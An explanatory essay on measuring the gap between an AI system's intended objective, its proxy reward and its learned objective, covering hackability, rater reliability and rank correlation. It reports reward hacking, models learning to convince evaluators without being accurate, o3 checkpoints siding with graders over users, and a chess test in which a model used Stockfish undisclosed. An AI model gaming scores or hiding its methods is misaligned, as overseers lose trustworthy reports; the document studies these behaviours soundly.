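# Measuring the gap between the objective an AI system pursues and the one its stakeholders intended

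## The intended objective, the proxy and the gap between them

Developers train and select AI systems using scores. A language model might earn a point whenever its code passes a set of tests, or be scored by a second model that predicts which answers people will like. The score stands in for something the developers want but cannot compute, such as code that works. The intended objective is what stakeholders want a system to achieve, and the proxy objective, or proxy, is the score used in its place during training or selection. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. Measuring the gap means estimating how far the score, or the behaviour that training on it produces, departs from the intended objective.

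People used proxies long before AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the everyday examples of people who count their steps because they care about their health, or count citations because they care about good research. Each count is related to what they value but leaves part of it out.

### Why systems run on proxies

Developers use a proxy because nobody can write down the intended objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that human preferences are noisy and expensive to collect, and that qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in code. So developers train a reward model to score outputs, using people's choices between pairs of answers. They can also have an AI judge make the choices, which is cheaper, but the score then inherits the judge's blind spots. For mathematics and code, they often use a program that checks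 the result. A program that checks only final answers is objective but narrow, because it gives full marks to a correct guess.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that sensible designers pick proxies that later fail because they picture a usual range of behaviour and choose a score that tracks the goal across that range. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two go together when people are driving. Cars trained for speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which raised average speed by keeping the highway clear but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

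Speed is what Neth calls a correlated proxy, a quantity that differs from the valued one but usually moves with it. Other proxies cover only some of the features that matter, or cover them all with the wrong weights. The gap can close in exceptional cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker tests for exactly what is wanted. Ordinary software is a harder case because a program can pass all its developers' tests and still fail on an input nobody tried.

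### Three gaps

A trained model may not pursue the score used to train it. Its choices may instead track another quantity that went along with high scores during training, called the learned objective. There are then three gaps to measure, one between each pair of the intended objective, the proxy and the learned objective, and evidence about one gap can be of very little use in estimating another.

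The gap between the intended objective and the proxy is a fault in the score, which the literature calls goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

An AI system can learn an objective that differs from the proxy even when the score is faultless. *AI Deception* (2025) calls this the inner alignment problem. In the standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Throughout training, reaching the coin had also meant reaching that place, so an agent pursuing either goal would have received the same score.

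The goal an agent pursues can also depend on its earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then let 108 agents choose between pairs of objects. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second round, even when the second goal shared none of them. An auditor who knew only the last proxy would therefore have misjudged these agents' goals.

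*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task. They used a form of context distillation, a technique that trains a model to reproduce, without a certain prompt, the outputs it gave with that prompt. According to figures they added under the post, half of the reasoning traces they analysed mentioned a test case and 32% included a stated intention to pass tests. The model may have picked up this reasoning along with the correct outcomes, but the counts alone don't show whether it did.

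The gap between the intention and the learned objective is the one that matters to people who use the finished system. It is not the sum of the other two gaps. A model rewarded for passing tests might come to aim at writing working programs, which departs from the proxy but matches the intention. Another model may learn to pursue the grader's approval faithfully, and so take on every fault in the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model seeking the grader's approval acts identically to one seeking the intended result. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. Intermediate checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training often sided with the grader over users or developers, and did so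 more as training went on.

An audit of a reward model therefore covers only the first gap. The term "deployed objective" refers to the objective at work in a system in use. It can mean the proxy, where a product picks among candidate answers by score, or the learned objective, where a trained model acts on its own. Anyone measuring it has to specify which one they mean.

### Policies, returns and the one-step case

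Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives a number to each step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing, stated as probabilities over actions in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is its average return:

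J(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's value also equals the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy does so. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts, and the main theorem of this section uses this linearity.

Most language model training fits a simpler case, in which the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and the episode ends after that one action. The policy assigns each answer a probability π(y | x), and its value on a prompt is the average score of the answers, weighted by those probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues describe training on human feedback as essentially this one-step problem, and expect the description to fit less well once developers optimise agents over many turns and tool calls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight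 of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) keeps the one-step notation for agents by treating the full interaction as a single output, which is valid as long as the environment and the available actions stay fixed.

Suppose a coding assistant receives one request and can give five answers. The intended score, r*, is the one a fully informed stakeholder would assign. The proxy score comes from visible tests. The last column gives the reference policy, which is the assistant's behaviour before anyone optimises it on the proxy.

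| Answer | Intended score (r*) | Proxy score | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0.149 |
| E | −10 | 8 | 0.001 |

Answer E passes the visible tests but breaks the program, and it is the only one of the five answers that the proxy scores wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts reward errors by their effect on training, classifies this kind of error as harmful. The proxy ranks a bad output above the best one, so maximising the proxy can lead to the bad output.

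### Four choices behind every measure

The gap between the proxy in the table and the intended objective depends on which cases we compare, which differences we ignore, how much optimisation we assume, and whose judgement we take as the standard. Every measure involves all four choices, whether or not its users notice them.

The measured gap depends on the coverage distribution, which is how the cases are weighted. A hundred answers drawn from the reference policy would contain no E about nine times in ten, and the proxy would then look perfect. If the five answers are weighted equally, one case in five is a disaster. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show how the weighting can change which model scores better. They imagine two driving models that learn by imitating people. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but copes worse with rare hazards. Because hazards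 are rare, A gets the better average score, even though it is the one that crashes. The paper's remedy is to make handling hazards a separate requirement, with its own distribution of cases, so that skill on wide roads can't make up for failing it.

Some differences between two scores don't affect behaviour. If 5 is added to every proxy score, or every score is multiplied by ten, a system that seeks high scores makes the same choices as before. This is why decision theorists treat a utility function as fixed only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, as Neth explains. Adding a different constant for each prompt also preserves the choice among answers to any one prompt, but it changes comparisons across prompts.

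Simple subtraction is still in use, though it makes sense only once both scores are on a common scale. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the intended score minus the proxy score, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute difference over the states and actions that a policy visits. For the answers in the table, weighted by their reference probabilities, that average is 0.018, all of it from answer E. If the test suite reported its results out of 100 instead of 10, the proxy scores would become 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the average difference would rise to about 22.5, even though the assistant's choices would be the same. Nearly all of the new total would come from B, C and D, which the proxy would still put in the right order and at the right relative distances. Wahi warns that such a gap depends on the proxy's units and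 offset, and advises against comparing it across unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

A measure can also ignore much more than units. Rankings ignore all distances between scores. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set a threshold of acceptable loss for each requirement, and in the simplest form of their measure, all losses within the threshold count the same.

A proxy that does little harm under weak optimisation can do great harm under strong optimisation. The reference policy gives answer E once in a thousand requests, but a system that maximises the proxy gives it every time. Optimisation pressure can also come from outside training. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate from a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Research on overoptimisation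 studies how the loss grows with pressure, and a single figure for the gap means little unless the amount of pressure is also reported.

The example uses the column headed r* as its standard, but in practice no one can look up such scores, and people's intentions are often ambiguous to begin with. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation actually measures. In their language model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model because they found that it too could be exploited under enough optimisation pressure. Such an experiment measures the gap between a better proxy and a worse one. This may be a good guide to the gap between the proxy and the intended objective, but researchers need to argue for that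 separately.

### Hackable proxies

One way to avoid most of these choices is to ask a yes-or-no question: could improvement on the proxy ever make things worse? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the question into a definition. Fix an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to that set, if it contains policies π and π′ such that

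J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J*(π′) < J*(π),

where J* is value by the intended score. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable. Units and constants drop out, because only the order of policies matters.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives credit for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because an outcome with a higher proxy score never has a lower true score. A proxy that gives credit only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms is an unhackable proxy. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the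 kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

The robot's choices are all-or-nothing, and there is far less room for an unhackable proxy when policies can mix their choices. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, which is roughly some policy together with every small variation on it. Over such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value. An informative proxy that ranks policies differently from the intended objective is therefore always hackable over such a set.

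This requirement is stricter than it sounds, because a proxy can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. If we delete answer E from the table and change the proxy score of D from 6 to 7, the proxy ranks all the remaining answers correctly. But a policy that gives D 60% of the time and A the rest scores higher on the proxy than a policy that always gives C (4.2 against 4), and lower on the intended score (3.6 against 4).

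This follows from the linearity of value. Each reward function has a direction in which a small change of policy increases its value fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the intended objective differ, some small change improves one and worsens the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses an argument of this kind to reprove the theorem as a special case of a more general result.

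Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because those sets also contain open subsets. For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some non-trivial, unhackable proxy differs from the intended objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee relative to a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the current proxy. But a language model's probabilities vary continuously during training, so a short list of policies is a poor description of the policies that training might produce.

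Almost every proxy is hackable under this definition, so calling a proxy hackable doesn't show whether it is a bad one. The altered proxy above is hackable because of a swap that loses 0.4 points of intended value, while the proxy in the table is hackable with a swap, from D to E, that loses 16. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true one, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

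One proposal is to ignore reversals below some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the error is in a system's model of its environment. It counts a reversal only if it is larger than ε in both the model and the real environment. The same reward function applies in both, so a single tolerance is enough. A proxy and an intended objective may have different units, so a tolerance in points has the same problem as subtracting one score from the other.

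Laidlaw and colleagues start from behaviour instead. They require a proxy to correlate with the intended score under a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy worse than the base by the intended score. This excludes reversals that no optimiser would reach, but the definition is still binary. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that a single baseline provides no scale, because a policy barely below it and a policy far below it get the same label. They object to hackability for a similar reason, since someone can know that a pair is hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy will do good or harm. Measuring the size of the gap requires reference points. Regret, the intended value lost by using one policy instead of a better one, is usually measured against the best attainable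 policy, and some authors divide it by the distance from best to worst. Marklund and colleagues would rather start from the value that people would have if they deployed no system, so that a system can fall well short of the best and still count as worth having.

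## Turning stakeholders' intentions into a standard of comparison

Calculating regret, or any other measure of the gap, requires data on what stakeholders want. The table in the coding example gave the intended scores, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from people's choices and ratings, written rules, or what happens after a system acts, and each of these sources is incomplete.

### Sources of evidence about intentions

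The pairwise choices that most reward models learn from are easy to make, and people don't need to share a scale to make them. The usual way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) for two answers picks x with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities. When β is near 0, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the answer they value more.

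Scores from this model have no fixed zero point or unit, so they can't show whether an answer is good enough to use. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) imagine a paralegal marking five AI-written case summaries on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits. The paralegal gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge who gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks every pair the same way, but the paralegal would accept three summaries and the judge none. All 33 configurations of AI judges they tested ordered pairs of answers better than chance, but the share of answers the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers whose ratings served as the standard.

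A full ranking of several answers gives many pairwise comparisons at once, all from the same person, unlike single choices collected from different people. However, it does not show whether first and second place are almost level or far apart.

Expert scores do give levels, so they can support a statement such as "61.1% of these answers are acceptable", as they do in Lyu and Thompson's data, where the workers reported experience in the occupation concerned. But raters may use the scale differently, and they can only mark down faults they notice. An expert who only skimmed answer E in the coding example, which passes the visible tests but breaks the program, might give it full marks.

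Developers also write their intentions down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI commit to providing such a document. A rubric is a checklist of what is intended for a single task. Written rules cover cases that nobody has rated, but their writers can't foresee everything, and someone still has to decide whether an output meets each item.

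Delayed outcomes, such as whether the software was still running a year later, come closest to what stakeholders care about. But they arrive late and have many other causes. They also exist only for the answer somebody acted on, so nobody learns what the rejected answer would have done.

### Reliability and the ceiling on agreement

Two people who rate the same answer often give different scores. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of such ratings, treats each one as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true scores, so ratings with no error have a reliability of 1. Random error widens the spread of the ratings without making them move with the proxy any more than before, and this shrinks the correlation between the two:

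observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of labels)

Suppose the proxy is a program that always gives the same output the same score, so its reliability is 1, and the human labels have a reliability of 0.64. A perfect proxy has a true correlation of 1 with the intention, but the auditor will observe a correlation of 1 × √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8 because of noise in the labels. By the same formula, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies a true one of 0.75.

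This correction requires an accurate estimate of reliability. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to human questionnaire data and warns that underestimated reliabilities for short scales inflated the corrected correlations. The procedure also has to cap corrected values at 1, the maximum possible correlation.

A better remedy is to average ratings from more raters. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n similar raters' ratings has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, single raters had reliabilities of about 0.25 to 0.40, and averages of eight had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84. Exceeding the 0.64 in the example takes three raters if each has a reliability of 0.40, and six if each has 0.25.

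Recent estimates of how reliably people rate language-model outputs are mostly modest. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability between 0.492 and 0.545 on three criteria, so even a perfect proxy could reach a correlation of only 0.70 to 0.74 with one rater's scores. The reliability of the averaged ratings was acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared random halves of their ratings and estimated a much lower reliability, 0.093, for the average rating of an occupation's answers. With that reliability, a perfect judge would show a correlation of about 0.30. They caution that the estimate doesn't apply to other levels of aggregation, such as single tasks.

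Other papers report the percentage of cases in which annotators agree. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports over 80% agreement among three annotators who checked samples of its test data. This percentage can't be compared with a reliability of 0.5 or used in the formula above, because it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each accept nine answers in ten at random will agree 82% of the time.

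A proxy can also outperform a human rater and still miss much of what the raters' consensus contains. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. Their consensus was reliable enough for a perfect scorer to reach a correlation of 0.99 with it, while a single trained rater reached 0.62. A proxy at 0.75 would do better than the typical rater but fall well short of 0.99.

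### Validity

Reliable labels can measure the wrong thing. If every rater prefers confident answers, their labels will agree closely but partly measure confidence. Construct validity is the extent to which labels measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Researchers check whether the labels agree with other measures of the same quality and whether they avoid correlating strongly with measures of other qualities.

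The attenuation formula can't correct for a bias that all the raters share, because it assumes that errors are random. The shared bias counts as part of the true score, so it raises the reliability of the labels and makes a proxy with the same bias look excellent. In the experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, feedback made systems more convincing without making them more accurate. An auditor who checked those systems against more ratings from the same evaluators would have seen an improvement.

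Labels or scores can also be valid for one use and invalid for another. Lyu and Thompson distinguish ordinal validity (which answer is better), cardinal validity (how good each answer is) and aggregate validity (whether averages over tasks and occupations agree). One AI judge in their audit differed from the workers by only 0.12 points on average but accepted 17.3 percentage points more of the answers because its scores bunched near the threshold.

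### When stakeholders disagree

The formula treats all disagreement as error, but raters may disagree because they want different things. Averaging the ratings of more people then gives a very reliable estimate of a compromise that may suit few of them.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, has a measure for what such a compromise costs. Voting rules see the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt the measure to training on human comparisons. The distortion of a method is the worst-case value, over all populations of users, of

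best attainable average utility ÷ average utility of the policy that the method produces.

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of what was possible. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

Their central result is that some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

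(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. This comes to 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5.

To put numbers on the population used in the proof, let β be 5 and suppose 2.5% of users value answer X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When X is compared with another answer, the minority nearly always picks X, and the majority picks the other answer slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so X wins half the time. Every other pair is also tied, so we can't tell from the data that the average utility of X is 2.5 times that of any other answer. The minority's preference is a hundred times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of choosing X only about 39 times as far from one half, because a probability can't go above 1.

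Gölz and colleagues then compare two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and trains the policy to score well on it. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat more than half the time. For large β, the bounds are roughly these:

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy kept near the reference policy |
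|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| NLHF | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | at least β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β |

RLHF does so badly in the last column because the comparisons may mostly involve answers that the policy will rarely give. In the paper's example, the policy can in effect choose only between two answers, but nearly all the data compare one of these with a third. A tiny minority loves the worse answer, so it beats the third answer slightly more often than the better answer does. The reward model therefore scores the worse answer higher, and RLHF picks it.

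These are worst cases, and they assume that it makes sense to add one person's utility to another's. Collecting rankings or extra comparisons from each user does not remove the β/2 bound for RLHF or NLHF, which pool everybody's choices. A method that analysed each person's choices separately might do better, because a person's repeated choices between the same two answers show how strongly they prefer one to the other.

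### Averages and groups

A policy that raises average utility can still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, sorted into overlapping groups by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Using Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) to train one mix of coffees for everybody raised average welfare above that of an untrained, even mix, but lowered it for several groups. The paper also measured each group's distortion, the ratio of the welfare its best single mix would provide to the welfare it received. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 under NLHF, 1.12 under the even mix, and 1.08 under a trained policy that could serve groups differently. An auditor who compared only average welfare would have chosen NLHF over the even mix and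 missed the losses to some groups.

Reporting results by group can change which proxy looks best. In CARB, a benchmark built by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reward models must pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, in ten languages that stand for ten cultures. The model with the best average, 76.5%, scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic. Among the top ten models, the one ranked tenth overall had the highest English score.

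Some tests set a separate standard for each user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one written to follow a particular user's rubric and one written to avoid it. Human raters scored the two kinds similarly for general quality but very differently for fit to the user. No reward model picked the answer that followed the rubric more than 75.94% of the time in any of three subject areas.

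That figure should be interpreted with care because the reward models were given no information about the user in the main test. They could do better than chance only where the user's wishes matched general taste, or where the rejected answer was slightly worse regardless of the user. Raters did score the rejected answers up to 0.67 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The score is therefore better evidence of how well general taste predicts one person's taste than of the models' ability to personalise. Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a trained model first turned the history into a rubric.

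### Ambiguous instructions

Stakeholders who agree with each other can still fail to say what they want. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 tasks, each with a fully specified version and six versions that left something vague or missing. When the constraints were unclear, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The researchers judged agents against the original constraints even when the instructions no longer mentioned them. Much of the drop therefore reflects the difference between the instructions and the intention, so it is weak evidence about what the agents were pursuing.

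Agents could ask users what an ambiguous instruction means, but they often don't. In five cases with ambiguous verbs in *AgentAbstain* (2026), no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Some avoided harm because they happened to choose the safer reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

A chess experiment from November 2026 shows how much a single phrase can matter. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays against a strong chess program. The prompt described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and gave points only for a win. Astra used a chess engine, Stockfish, in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a definition requiring the decisions to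 come from the model's own thinking. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, did not use the engine, and lost all five.

Hoang then tried 41 prompt variants, in three games each, to find a shorter fix that didn't forbid the engine outright. Hoang tested the five most promising variants in ten new games each. Three led to no engine use, one to a single use and one to three uses. The variant with a single use made the simplest change, replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning".

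Five games are enough to show that the wording mattered. If it had made no difference, the five engine-free games among the 25 would all have fallen under the new prompt only about once in 53,000 times. The new rate may still be well above zero, since a model that used the engine in 45% of games would go five games without it one time in twenty. The fresh runs reduce this uncertainty and also guard against choosing a prompt that did well in its first three games by chance.

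The counts don't show why Astra used the engine. It may have taken "your ability" to include its tools, which Hoang finds plausible for a model trained to use them. Or it may have understood the unstated rule and ignored it until someone spelled it out, which would have produced the same results. Hoang argues that the experiment weakens the case for deliberate cheating, but grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. In a comment under the post, Brendan Long objects that using an AI safely requires knowing beforehand that it will do what was intended, and that trying every phrasing until one works is no substitute. I think both are right about different gaps. Astra's behaviour differed from what the tester wanted in all 20 games, but an ambiguous prompt is a poor way to find out whether the learned objective was the cause.

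### Contradictions and gaps in written specifications

A longer specification can settle more ambiguities, but it also has more rules that may conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) checked the text of OpenAI's Model Spec for such conflicts. The researchers split it into 405 rules, grouped the related ones, and had a language model search each group for two rules that no response could satisfy together. Both rules had to have the same level of authority, because the document's ranking of levels already settles conflicts between them. The language model also had to describe a concrete situation in which the conflict arose and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved it. It reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five.

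In one of the five, a user asks for comments in code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires that code meant for use should typically run. A defender of the document could cite the word "typically" and call this case an exception. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began internal discussions.

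Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for flaws in model specs by testing how models behave. They generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, gave them to twelve models, and found wide disagreement in more than 70,000. Three AI judges then checked samples of answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models failed this check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

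Some of these failures came from contradictions between rules. In one scenario, helping the user broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Other scenarios exposed gaps in the document. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain home-made firearms, but some suggested safer options and others offered nothing. The judges passed them all because the document gave no grounds for preferring the more helpful refusals.

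The judges also interpreted the rules differently. For example, they disagreed over whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution at a parent's request breaks the requirement to be factual. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about half expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to judges' errors, but the researchers attribute most of it to differences in interpretation.

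Anthropic's summary of the same study reports thousands of contradictions and ambiguities, far more than the count of five, but the two studies counted different things. Xie and colleagues excluded vagueness, and their method can't measure how many conflicts the language model missed. They also object to inferring flaws from behaviour, since models may disagree because of their training or abilities, and this approach misses any contradiction that every model resolves in the same way.

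Flaws in a specification carry over into any score that uses it as the standard. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where principles conflict or are incomplete, annotators and training algorithms have to decide what to do, and their choices become part of the labels. OpenAI has turned its Model Spec into compliance tests, on which its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s. It expected some improvement over older models simply because the Model Spec had changed since it trained the older ones. Readers can therefore interpret a compliance rate only if they know which version of the specification it used. Cases where the rules conflict are worth scoring separately, since no model could have passed them.

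## Rank correlation and what it predicts

Rank measures compare how the proxy orders outputs with how stakeholders would order them. Because these measures depend only on order, they can be calculated directly from people's pairwise choices, and the proxy's scores don't need to share a unit with the stakeholders' scores. Developers use rank measures mainly to choose a reward model before they spend money training a system with it, so a good measure should predict which reward model will produce the better system.

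### Accuracy, tau and rho

Ranking accuracy is the share of compared pairs that the proxy puts in the intended order. The five answers in the coding example make ten pairs. The proxy orders the six pairs among A, B, C and D correctly but gets the four pairs that include E wrong, because it scores E, the worst answer, highest, so its accuracy is 60%.

Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs, P, minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, Q, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Tau runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. When there are no ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so either can be calculated from the other.

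Spearman's rho uses each answer's position in the two orders. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

| Answer | Intended rank | Proxy rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0, the value we would expect from two unrelated orders. Rho is lower than tau because squaring gives one answer four places out much more weight than four answers one place out combined.

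Ties need a rule, and they are common in practice because many proxies give only a pass or a fail. Kendall's tau-b is the usual version of tau for tied data:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X is the number of pairs tied only under the proxy and Y the number tied only in the intended order. Suppose the test suite fails A and B and passes C, D and E. Four pairs are then in the right order, two are in the wrong order (A with E, and B with E), and the other four are tied under the proxy. Tau-b is 2/√(10 × 6), or about 0.26. Accuracy depends on the convention. It is 40% if ties count as errors, 60% if each counts as half right, and 67% if we leave them out. For rho, tied answers share the average of the ranks they would have filled, and rho is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

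All of these figures give the five answers equal weight. We could instead draw pairs from the reference policy, as a developer does who samples the assistant's current answers and asks people to compare them. Two independent draws give different answers with probability

1 − (0.30² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.149² + 0.001²) = 0.7353.

The probability that exactly one of the two answers is E is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0020. The proxy gets only those pairs wrong. The two answers differ with probability 0.7353, so the proxy's accuracy on pairs of different answers is 1 − 0.0020/0.7353, or 99.7%.

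Both calculations use the same proxy with the same single error, but answer E appears in four pairs out of ten under equal weights and in only about one in 370 under the reference policy. The 99.7% is therefore a poor guide to what happens once training makes E more common. Neither figure reflects how bad E is, since every number above would stay the same if E's intended score were −0.1 instead of −10.

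### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

For an agent that acts over many steps, rank correlation compares rankings of whole runs, called trajectories. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) adapt tau-b to this case and call the measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder ranks some trajectories, or compares some pairs of them. The developer computes each trajectory's return under a candidate reward function and discount factor, and orders the same pairs by return. The coefficient is tau-b between the two sets of orderings. Computing it doesn't require a true reward function or a trained agent.

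The ranked items can also be gambles over trajectories, which the reward function orders by expected return. In the paper's driving example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. People would put these outcomes in the same order, so the coefficient over the three is 1. A fourth option is a way of driving that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings now disagree on one of the six pairs, so the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

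The fault is in the distance between the scores, since a crash would have to lower the score by more than 90 for the reward function to match people's preferences. Comparing single outcomes can't reveal this kind of fault, which also made the altered proxy in the first section hackable even though it ranked every answer correctly.

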